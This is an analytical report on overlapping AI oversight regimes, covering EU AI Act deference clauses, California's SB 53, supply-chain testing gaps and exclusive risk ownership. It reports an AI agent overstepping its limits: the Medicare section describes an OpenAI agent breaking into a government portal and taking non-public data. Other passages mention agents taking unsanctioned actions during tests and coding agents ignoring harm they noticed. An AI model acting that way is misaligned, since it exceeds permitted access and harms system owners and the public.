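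Nothing is missing yet, because the AI Act's duties for products haven't begun either. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to these acts and can extend that by two, so the Commission would need to send them a text by early April 2028 to allow the full four months and still meet the date.

The legislators first removed machinery from the AI Act's direct coverage, then gave the Commission a deadline for the replacement. If the Commission misses it, the AI Act's requirements don't come back. Under Article 2(13), by contrast, the old duty continues until the Commission has finished its work. The same preamble records that earlier deadlines under the Act slipped.

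An interim rule protects against late standards, but not against late delegated acts. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow the AI Act's standards, and officials will presume that its machine meets the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements. If the delegated acts are late, the new requirements won't exist, and a manufacturer would have no legal duty to follow the AI Act's standards.

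The gap would be partial, because machinery law already requires machines to be safe in general and has some rules on safety components that use machine learning. For example, the manufacturer of a robot arm that stops when its camera detects a person would still have to show that the stop works. It might not have to show that the training images included people in wheelchairs, which is the sort of issue the AI Act's data requirements are meant to cover.

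Even if the delegated acts arrive on time, they may leave out Article 26 of the AI Act. The regulation requires them to reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but it doesn't list Article 26. A factory that uses the robot arm is its deployer, and Article 26 would have required it to put competent people in charge of overseeing the system. Employers' duties under workplace safety law may well cover much of this, but nothing in the text appears to require anyone to check.

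Such lists can omit relevant provisions, as happened with aviation. The original AI Act required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when making certain aviation rules. Regulation 2026/1744 had to extend that duty to further articles of the aviation law so that the requirements would be "fully covered". For Section B products generally, the preamble says only that their laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course", although machinery has a set date.

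### The dispute over medical devices

On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted to move medical devices and other regulated products to Section B, in a package that passed by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council wanted to keep both laws in force for devices, and MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, acknowledges that the Council's position prevailed. The compromise reached in May moved only machinery.

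Industry mainly objects to duplicate compliance costs. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimated in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in such costs in the first year. In the same statement, it complained that medical device makers, 95 percent of them smaller firms by its count, had been left out. The €600,000 figure is an upper limit from an interested party, drawn from a 2025 study of AI standards. Device makers may face similar costs, but the figure isn't an estimate for them.

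MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a separate assessment of AI in medical devices would repeat existing requirements "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". For example, a company that develops software to detect cancer in tissue samples must already prove under device law that the software works for patients, and must keep monitoring it after sale. The association also argues that the risk to a patient can't be separated from the device, so one framework should handle both.

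The second point is a good one. A biased cancer detector is a problem of the model and the clinic together, just as a cracked stent coating is a problem of the drug and the mesh together. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act doesn't create a separate assessment for devices. It adds its requirements to the assessment that device law already requires, and the same notified body, if qualified, can usually check both sets. This does add work, but the work is largely extra questions, so the dispute is about whether those questions are new.

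The MDCG, the EU's coordination group of national device regulators, wrote in its 2025 guidance that the device rules address the risks of medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter, lists requirements that would stop applying if medical devices moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. They include the examination of training data for bias and safeguards against *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. CPME's *European doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) adds the risk that a model's performance degrades over time.

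Device law requires manufacturers to control all of a product's risks, so a good reviewer could demand evidence on bias today, but another could skip the question without breaking any rule. An explicit requirement for this evidence makes the omission visible in the file, as with pre-filled syringes.

Supporters of the move reply that device law would gain explicit AI requirements. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would put devices in Section B and leave the Commission to update the device requirements with the AI Act in mind. The German Medical Association (2026) recognises the aim but doubts the method. By its account, the proposal allows the Commission to amend the requirements, whereas the machinery clause obliges it to. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that the AI safeguards would lapse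 unless the Commission later restored them, and that developers might have to redesign products abruptly if it did.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against Parliament's version, points out that products in Section B keep the label "high-risk" even though most high-risk duties no longer apply to them. A hospital buyer could easily take the label to mean that somebody has checked the system against the AI Act. The same point applies to machinery.

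The argument has moved to the revision of device law. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, responded by warning about exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but its complaint suggests the move to Section B is still being considered. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* reports that the Council was still working towards its own position in June. AI in medical devices remains in Section A, and both laws will apply to it from August 2028 unless this changes.

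### California's federal clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train AI models using the most computing power. It requires them, among other things, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that companies can follow instead. That document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

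SB 53 doesn't name any federal document, so the clause has no effect until the office designates one. The office has no deadline, and companies must keep reporting to California until it acts. The clause covers only incident reports, so a designation wouldn't excuse large developers from publishing their safety frameworks.

California's law addresses several problems that the European clauses leave open. A company that wants to use the federal route must tell the office, so there is a record of which companies rely on which federal standard. If the company then breaks that standard, it also breaks California's law, even if the federal document was only guidance. If the document stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

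However, the federal document doesn't have to require companies to send their reports to California. The state could keep its power to punish a company for hiding an incident but lose the reports that help its officials notice problems. It would then depend on a federal agency to read the reports and pass on whatever mattered, and SB 53 can't require it to do either.

### When deference turns into assumed coverage

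For FSIS and the egg barns, the hardest thing to prove was that one body did less *because of* another. With a deference clause, that link is written into the law. It remains uncertain whether the other law covers the risk, and the clauses differ in who confirms that it does and in what happens if nobody confirms it in time.

| Clause | Who vouches for the other law | By when | If the work is late |
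|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(13) | Commission | 2 August 2027 | Both laws apply in full |
| Cybersecurity | Manufacturer | Before sale | AI Act requirement stands |
| Very large platforms | Platform and the auditor it pays | Yearly, and before critical new features | AI Office can investigate afterwards |
| Machinery | Commission | 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements don't return |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No deadline | Companies keep reporting to California |

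Machinery is the only row in the table where a delay in the delegated acts can by itself create a gap. The regulation could have prevented this with one more sentence keeping the AI Act's requirements in force for machinery until those acts apply. Manufacturers would fairly object that they might then have to prepare for two sets of rules, but the Commission could spare them this by finishing the acts early.

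Strictly, a late machinery rule would create a gap in authority rather than a case of assumed coverage. AI Act authorities would know that machinery was no longer theirs, and machinery inspectors would have no specific AI requirement to enforce. The factory that bought the robot would be more likely than either regulator to assume wrongly that the risk was covered. Regulators are more likely to make that mistake about each other under clauses that leave both regimes some power. On large platforms, for example, DSA staff may think the AI Office is examining the ranking tool while the AI Office waits for the DSA assessment.

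A finding of equivalence can meet its deadline and still be wrong. AIG's European supervisors had a formal finding that the American supervisor was "equivalent", but they learned little from it about what that agency actually examined. The Commission could avoid repeating this by reading a sample of notified bodies' files before it limits a duty under Article 2(13). If the files on cancer-detection software regularly contain tests for different groups of patients, the Commission can rely on that coverage. Otherwise, only the AI Act's requirement is likely to produce those tests. The article neither requires nor prohibits this sampling.

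A correct finding that two laws are equivalent can also go out of date, and for medical devices this could happen quickly. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties device law already matches, while Parliament and the Council are rewriting device law. If the Commission finds the present rules equivalent and the revision then reduces independent checks, as TÜV-Verband fears, the AI Act duty will remain limited on the basis of rules that have since changed. Article 2(13) doesn't end the limit when that happens. Parliament or the Council can withdraw the Commission's power to adopt acts setting such limits, but existing acts would stay in force, so the Commission would have to notice the change and amend the act that set the limit.

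## Gaps between AI developers, outside evaluators, deployers and regulators

Deference clauses are published, so anyone can look up what one regime has left to another. Companies that build and use AI also rely on each other's checks, but they may never write down which checks each is leaving to the other.

An AI model can pass through several companies before it reaches the people it affects. A developer trains the model, an integrator adapts it for a purpose such as answering bank customers' questions, and a deployer, here the bank, uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided among them, though it calls the integrator the "deployer" and the bank the "user". Developers know their model's limits but not how customers will use it. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model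 for the settings where the harm happens. The bank understands its own use best but may know nothing about limits the developer found long ago.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may not reach the bank. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when the parts are put together, so nobody has a warning to pass on. Better disclosure would help with the first problem but not the third, which requires somebody to test the finished product.

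### A mortgage assistant

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant for customers who have fallen behind on their mortgages. The table shows one plausible way to divide the work of checking the assistant.

| Party | What it checks | What it leaves out | Who it may think covers that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests | Mortgage rules and the bank's records | Integrator or bank |
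| Outside evaluator | Dangerous abilities of the model it was given | Everything added to the model later | Integrator or bank |
| Integrator | Whether the assistant finds the right document | Whether the final answer is correct | Developer |
| Bank | Tone, speed and complaints during a trial | Whether the final answer is correct | Developer and integrator |
| Financial regulator | The bank's procedures for managing risk | The assistant itself | Bank |

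Each party has done some work in good faith, but none has checked whether customers get correct answers. Suppose the developer reports that its model answers correctly 98 percent of the time when it has the right document, and the integrator reports that its search finds the right document 95 percent of the time. If a wrong document always leads to a wrong answer, the assistant answers correctly about 93 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.95). A bank that relied on the developer's figure would expect 200 wrong answers in 10,000 but get about 690.

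The parties in the table have not all made the same mistake. A party has assumed coverage only if it had the power to examine the risk itself. The developer probably can't see the bank's records, so it couldn't have run this test. If the bank, which could have run it, skipped it because it thought its suppliers had done it, that is assumed coverage in the full sense. Much the same applies to the integrator if it had access to realistic records.

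A developer can protect itself by stating in its documentation that customers must test the model for their own purposes. A bank that reads this can no longer claim to have been misled, but it may still not run the test, either because it lacks the staff or because it prefers not to know the results.

The problem gets harder with agents, which choose their own steps and can call on other AI systems. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may recruit untrustworthy helpers and that its behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions. A test before launch can't fully cover helpers the agent hasn't chosen yet. The agents may not make up for this limit themselves, since coding agents in the team experiments tended to keep to their own modules even when they noticed harm.

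### What 480 incidents can show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) gives a figure for how often real failures slip past several regimes at once. It compares 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, with three frameworks: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. It counts 47 incidents, or 9.8 percent, as non-compliant under two or more frameworks, and concludes that having several sets of rules "does not function as a safety net by default".

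That may well be true, but the 9.8 percent is weak evidence for it.

Mumtaz and colleagues used automated searches of the incident reports to look for signs of measures such as monitoring, notification and recalls. Most of these reports describe what went wrong in public. A journalist writing about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice has little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan, and might not know whether there is one. A company could therefore monitor its product carefully and still be counted as a failure. The researchers say they aren't making legal findings, and they recommend comparing their coding with experts' judgments.

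A bigger problem is that they treated missing evidence differently depending on the law. They counted 370 incidents (77.1 percent) as non-compliant with the AI Act because the reports contained no evidence of monitoring. Of the 219 incidents they assessed under the GDPR, they classed 92.2 percent as "insufficient evidence" and only 9 (4.1 percent) as non-compliant.

This choice largely determines the result. If silence had counted the same way under the GDPR as under the AI Act, 211 incidents would have failed the GDPR. Since 370 of the 480 incidents failed the AI Act, at least 101 (21 percent) would then have failed both laws. If silence under the AI Act had instead counted as "insufficient evidence", probably only a handful would have failed both.

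Only 9 cases failed under the GDPR, so at least 38 of the 47 overlapping cases must have failed under both the AI Act and the NIST framework. For both, the researchers looked for evidence of monitoring in the same reports, so a single missing sentence could contribute to two failures.

It is also unclear whether anyone had broken a rule. The study appeared in May 2026, and even on the AI Act's original timetable, the monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems would not have started until that August. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules. The NIST framework is voluntary and no body checks compliance with it, so it isn't an oversight regime in the sense used here. Of the three, only the GDPR was binding throughout the period, and the reports contained the least information about it.

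The study's most striking comparison has a related flaw. It rated 87.5 percent of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. But they also partly judged whether there had been monitoring by how the incident came to light, so incidents that companies found by monitoring were always likely to be rated compliant.

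Outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, detected 456 of the 480 incidents. That share may be too high, because faults that a company finds and fixes quietly may never appear in a public database. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that a system has no problems just because its supplier hasn't reported any.

None of this evidence measures how often each overseer assumes another covers a risk. Someone would have to review individual incidents and find out what each overseer believed about the others. The rate could be much higher or lower than 9.8 percent.

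### Counting rules instead of failures

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 dealt with 24 risks. The grades were no mention, a brief mention, or a detailed account of measures against the risk, typically at least a paragraph long. For every risk that came up, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it gave detailed measures.

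| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 44.7% |
| Failure of governance | 267 | 107 | 40.1% |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The shares are easy to misread. Toxic content has the highest share and security looks neglected, yet more than four times as many documents give detailed measures on security as on toxic content. One good, binding rule may be enough to deal with a risk, but fifty more documents that mention the risk in passing would lower its share.

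The collection also includes proposals that never became law, and it mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI. That omission matters a great deal for finance. Experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad group of risks mentioned it. Banks already answer to many regulators under laws that don't mention AI. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as proof of inadequate oversight.

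The study notes that cybersecurity documents may call for several departments to coordinate without assigning any of them a specific task, and that the departments may then shift responsibility among themselves if nothing else specifies who does what. An official who reads such a document could reasonably conclude that the matter was being dealt with. These conditions favor a regulatory commons, though the study doesn't show any department actually declining to act.

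A second mapping, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), scores six regimes on how far they reach each stage of an AI system's operation, from the source data to the system's actions. A score of 0 means that no provision reaches the stage, and 3 means that a specific, enforceable duty does. On agents, the four binding regimes all score 0: the EU's AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules, and American federal and state law. The NIST framework and an international management standard, both voluntary, score 1.

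They say this is because no instrument defines how one AI system may delegate authority to another. If a deployer's agent links several companies' systems using tools that the deployer picked, each system may have a provider responsible for the AI Act's main duties, but the combination has none. The mortgage assistant had the same problem, except that here the law is unclear about who should have tested the combination.

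The scores are Darapaneni and colleagues' own interpretation, and they invite readers who disagree to change them and recalculate. Agents are still subject to the law where the score is zero. For example, as they note in their chapter on financial rules, American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit "whoever or whatever decided". The zeros probably exaggerate the gap wherever a sector's regulator already governs the decision. They seem fairer when an agent departs from its task and does something no sector regulator expected.

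### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

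OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws heavily on the Guardian's reporting, states that the agent reached four government systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
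| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

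Nobody seems to have had a clear legal duty to report the breach to the government. According to the Thai news site RYT9's (2026) report on a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, each company could decide whether to tell the authorities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that OpenAI had tried to work out its own standard for when to notify and would support a law so that it didn't have to decide alone. An Anthropic representative was also open to a reporting law.

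Rules elsewhere wouldn't have closed this gap. The GDPR requires companies to notify a European authority of a breach within 72 hours, but only if it involves personal data. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but not to the Australian government.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and for how the company handled it. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full description, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. This is a common and understandable reason for delay, since a half-finished report can be wrong. But the delay left the website's owner unaware of a vulnerability that someone else could have exploited.

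### Did anyone rely on anyone?

The breach has several features of assumed coverage. OpenAI could see what its agent had done, Services Australia could inspect its own server, and neither acted for a long time. But the case lacks a belief by either organisation that the other was covering the risk. Nothing in the documents suggests that OpenAI left its agent unwatched because it expected Services Australia to notice an intruder. Services Australia probably didn't know the agent existed, so it can hardly have relied on OpenAI to control it.

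A missing duty and a poor hand-off explain the case better. OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although the email also said that its model had got in and read internal files. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency checked that inbox once a day, so nearly 36 hours passed before anyone opened the email. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency took another eleven days to ask OpenAI for details.

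OpenAI may have thought on the evening of 10 September that the Australian government was dealing with the breach, though the published messages don't settle this. If it did, it was wrong, and this was a small case of assumed coverage that lasted about a day. Either way, sending a report doesn't mean that someone has taken responsibility for it.

Government bodies were also slow to pass the news along. The AI Safety Institute, which one might expect to be among the first to hear about a misbehaving agent, learned of this one nine days after the email. It had no obvious place in the reporting chain from a tip-off inbox to the national cyber agency.

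On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it wants a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Until then, an official elsewhere who has read only the headlines might think that companies already have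 to report.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay that angered the public. If Australia had copied the 72-hour rule and counted from when OpenAI documented the breach, the report would have arrived around 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after a separate incident in July. To shorten those 54 days, someone would have to monitor the agents while they run.

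There was also no deployer, because OpenAI was running its own agent for training and evaluation. The usual case of a customer trusting the developer's tests therefore doesn't apply, and many rules wouldn't reach this stage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. It also cites a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The incidents involving four government websites in one month might look rather different if they were assessed together.

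### What an outside evaluation covers

An outside evaluator who had tested one of OpenAI's public models in June might have correctly found that its safeguards worked, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal didn't have those safeguards. An evaluation covers one version of a model, with particular protections and tools, at a particular time, and anyone who relies on it needs to know all of these.

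A model that only answers questions can describe how to break into a server, but it can't do it. An evaluator might test the model in that form and correctly report that it caused no damage. If the developer later gives the model internet access through a browser, the report is still accurate about the version tested but nearly useless for judging what damage the model could now cause. The evaluator may assume that the developer will order new tests, while the developer may think that the model has already passed.

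Testing agents with real tools carries its own risks. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action during capability tests, across ten evaluation runs. So when an evaluation covers more of what an agent can do, someone also needs to oversee the evaluation itself.

Evaluators may also lack the power to act on a bad result. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Almost every evaluation body they found had no power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Several still look well covered on paper. Eleven have at least one provision in each of the four areas the researchers studied, from assessing risks to reporting incidents, but only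 five have more than one in every area.

An evaluator without powers can still embarrass a developer or give its findings to a regulator that has powers. Without some such way to prompt action, its work doesn't cover the risk, just as the egg official's discovery of sewage didn't. The study excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, so it provides little information about the bodies closest to those developers.

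Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, can also mislead buyers. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks. It doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A bank that asks its supplier for this certificate and then skips its own tests is treating an audit of management processes as evidence that the system gives sound mortgage advice.

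### How far an audit should reach

Mumtaz and colleagues propose quarterly external audits for systems in the riskiest categories, including those where discrimination or safety failures are the concern. Other systems would have audits every six or twelve months. Companies would also check each system against the NIST framework before launch and combine their compliance with all applicable frameworks into one score.

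This specifies how often to audit, and against which rules, more precisely than what the auditor should examine. Quarterly audits of the developer's documents could miss the mortgage assistant's errors every time. The single score has a similar weakness. If all nine provisions counted equally, a company that satisfied eight would score 89 percent, even if the ninth was the only one that required anybody to watch the system. A list of the risks nobody has examined would be less convenient than a score but more informative.

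Darapaneni and colleagues want companies to keep a chain of records for each action an agent takes, from the source data to the result, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. In their example, an agent books a medical test even though the patient's notes say the patient has declined further testing. An auditor could use a record of where the agent's instructions came from to find out whether it had missed the note, ignored it or followed a conflicting instruction. Without that record, the auditor might see only that a test was booked.

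Such records would be most useful where they pass from one company to the next, but auditors are least likely to have access there. The bank can let its auditor see the assistant's answers but can't open the developer's files. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should consider what each company in the chain contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while leaving the regulated firm primarily responsible. To apply that approach, an auditor would need some right to question the suppliers. Developers would object, with some justification, that they can't open their files to every customer's auditors.

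Company auditors have long faced this difficulty, and their rules require a lead auditor either to supervise another firm's work or to publish how the two firms divided the audit. AI auditors could adopt either rule. The second would take less work, since the bank's auditor would only have to state that it had not examined the model and name whoever had.

Some of the most useful tests don't require access to any company's files, though. An auditor could put 200 typical questions to the finished mortgage assistant, using realistic customer records, and have someone who knows the rules check the answers. With the error rates above, the auditor should expect about 14 wrong answers, rather than the 4 implied by the developer's figure alone. Finding out which company's part caused the errors would take longer, but the bank would already know it shouldn't let the assistant talk to customers.

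## Whether each risk should have one exclusive owner

In the mortgage example, five parties each checked something, but none checked whether customers got correct answers. An obvious remedy is to make one party responsible for that question and tell the others to leave it alone. Lawmakers have tried this elsewhere. Since 2018, American hospitals running a joint study funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have generally had to accept one ethics board's decision instead of each asking its own. In July 2026, the EU gave one office sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against certain AI systems.

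### Three meanings of ownership

"Owning" a risk can mean having the sole power to act on it. It can mean having a duty, which the owner can't delegate, to find out whether the risk is under control. Or it can mean being liable, so that the owner pays or loses something if harm occurs.

Liability for a risk, the duty to know about it, and the power to examine or fix it don't always belong to the same body. A fire insurer is liable for a warehouse it has never visited and can't order anyone to repair. The partner who leads a group audit under ISA 600 has a duty to know about the whole group, but other firms do much of the work. FREP had almost sole power to examine Wirecard's accounts while BaFin waited for substantial doubts, yet FREP didn't accept that it had to find out about fraud by senior management.

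An owner with a duty to know about a risk can rely on another body's test results, but it has to read them, and it can't excuse itself later by saying it thought somebody else had checked. Other bodies can examine the same risk without weakening that duty. Ownership becomes *exclusive* only when those bodies lose their power or their duty to supervise the risk. Giving the owner sole power creates most of the dangers of exclusive ownership, and most of the benefits people expect from it come from the duty to know.

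### The argument

Supporters of exclusive ownership need four claims to be true:

1. Risks fall between overseers because no single body is answerable for them.
2. Naming one owner removes the belief that some other body will act.
3. Closing those gaps prevents more harm than a second look would have prevented.
4. Risks divide cleanly enough for each to have its own owner.

### Answerable bodies can fail too

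The claim about answerability fits the egg packing plants, where officials disagreed in public about who was responsible for them. It fits the New England Compounding Center (NECC) badly, because FDA and the state pharmacy board already agreed that the board was primarily responsible. Naming the board as the owner would only have restated this.

A supporter could reply that the board was formally responsible but not really accountable, because its members faced no consequences for going easy on NECC until patients died. That is a fair point, but the proposal then also requires somebody to watch the owner closely enough to notice that it is failing, and a rule that keeps every other body away makes that harder.

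### Where the false belief goes

Naming an owner seems to change behaviour. In Diekmann's game, the job always gets done if everyone knows which player will do it, and the changes that helped the teams of AI agents most included naming a safety lead. Neither result required barring anyone else from helping.

Exclusive ownership may also lead the other bodies, who know the risk belongs to the owner, to assume wrongly that the owner is dealing with it. Under the three tests, this wouldn't count as assumed coverage if the other bodies had no power over the risk, but the risk would be just as unexamined.

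Suppose a data protection authority notices that a hiring tool rejects nearly everyone over fifty. If only an employment regulator is responsible for age discrimination, the data authority can send that regulator a letter, but it has little reason to train its own staff to recognise the problem, and after a few years it will probably stop noticing such cases.

### What a second look is worth

Whether one owner beats two overseers depends on how often the two leave a risk to each other. Let *g* be the chance that neither examines the risk, and *q* the chance that both miss a fault when they do examine it. A fault then gets past them with probability

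*g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*

A single owner fails to look with probability *f* and misses a share *m* of faults when it does look, so a fault gets past it with probability

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

The two arrangements do equally well when

*g* = (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

This leaves out the case where only one of the two overseers checks. The table uses the earlier 10 percent miss rate for each overseer and shows how large *g* must be before the single owner does better.

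| How the two overseers' misses go together | If the owner always looks | If the owner fails to look 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (both miss 1%) | 9% | 14% |
| Correlation of 0.5 (both miss 5.5%) | 5% | 10% |
| Identical (both miss 10%) | 0% | 5% |

If two agencies read the same company file in the same way, even a small chance that neither reads it justifies giving the risk to a single owner. If they use different evidence, a single owner is justified only if they leave the risk to each other at least about one time in ten. Nobody seems to have measured how often real regulators do this, so whether a single owner is better can't be settled in general. Someone deciding about a particular pair can at least look up how often each has inspected.

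The owner might also improve if it inherited the other body's staff. If that cut its miss rate to 5 percent, it would do slightly better than the correlated pair, even if the pair never left a gap. But this only works if legislators transfer the money along with the duty.

A second overseer sometimes adds its own rules as well as another review. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, includes the option of making FDA the sole regulator for protecting people in clinical trials. Many trials now also fall under the Common Rule, a regulation that 20 federal departments and agencies share. The change would end some duplication, but FDA's requirements are less strict in some areas, such as additional protections for vulnerable groups.

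### Where one risk ends and another begins

The cracked stent coating and the coat that hides its wearer from a camera both involved the boundary between two specialists' areas, and research ethics has a similar boundary. According to the National Academies, ethics boards disagree about whether studies of some AI tools count as clinical investigations of medical devices, and therefore about whether to follow FDA's rules or the health department's. If FDA became the sole regulator of clinical investigations, how a study was classified would determine who protected its participants.

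A list of owners for individual risks also leaves out combinations of risks. With *n* risks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 24 risks that Hung and colleagues used would produce 276 pairs. Most are probably harmless, but the harmful ones are hard to identify in advance, and some accidents happen only when three risks combine.

Supporters can answer that legislators should assign outcomes instead of components. Someone who owns the risk that customers get wrong answers about their mortgages has to consider the search, the model, and how they work together. A default owner could take any outcome not assigned to someone else. This is a good answer for harms that people can already name, though the owner would need the right to question every supplier.

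Giving a risk one exclusive owner works less well when the danger first appears somewhere the owner can't see. American universities have committees that oversee the safety of work with dangerous microbes, and some of these committees now also judge whether the research could help someone build a weapon. The National Academies set out an option to move most of the weapons review to the federal agencies that fund the work, which have access to intelligence and security expertise. The drawback is that an unexpectedly dangerous result would appear in the university's laboratory, where people would have less responsibility for spotting it.

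### When the owner fails

If only one body may supervise a risk, no other body can correct its mistakes. It can reduce this danger by having two teams work separately, which should catch random slips. But both teams have the same director, budget and lawyers, so if the lawyers wrongly conclude that the agency has no power over barns, neither team will inspect them.

Having one exclusive owner also means that an industry seeking lenient treatment has only one body to win over. But it stops firms from shopping around for the weakest overseer, unless a firm can influence which owner it gets, as NECC did by keeping up the appearance of a pharmacy.

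The body that owns a risk may lack the powers it needs, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did to some extent at AIG. Making such a body liable gives the public someone to blame after a disaster without giving anyone more control beforehand. It may also discourage the body from reporting problems, since each report would be evidence against it. Legislators who want an owner therefore have to decide what powers it will have before they assign its duties.

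### The AI Office

Article 75(1) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, makes the EU's AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the Act for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

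Four exceptions apply to systems in the general-purpose group. National authorities keep responsibility for systems related to products in Annex I, such as medical devices, and for those that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. They also keep responsibility for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and for those used in the administration of justice. According to the preamble, national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision.

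The office's exclusive power covers providers. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an unrelated company that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring assistant from the developer of the underlying model | AI Office | National authority |
| The same kind of assistant, made by another company with that model | National authority | National authority |
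| Job-ranking tool built into a very large platform | AI Office | National authority |
| Safety system for a power grid, from the developer of the underlying model | National authority | National authority |

The two hiring assistants pose much the same risk but have different supervisors. If the model's developer bought the other company, the AI Office would take over supervision of that company's assistant, even if the software stayed the same. Ownership is at least easier to check than whether a pharmacy has real prescriptions. But supervision of the other company's assistant is still divided, because the Commission alone supervises the general-purpose model underneath it. A fault could come from the model, from what the company added, or from both.

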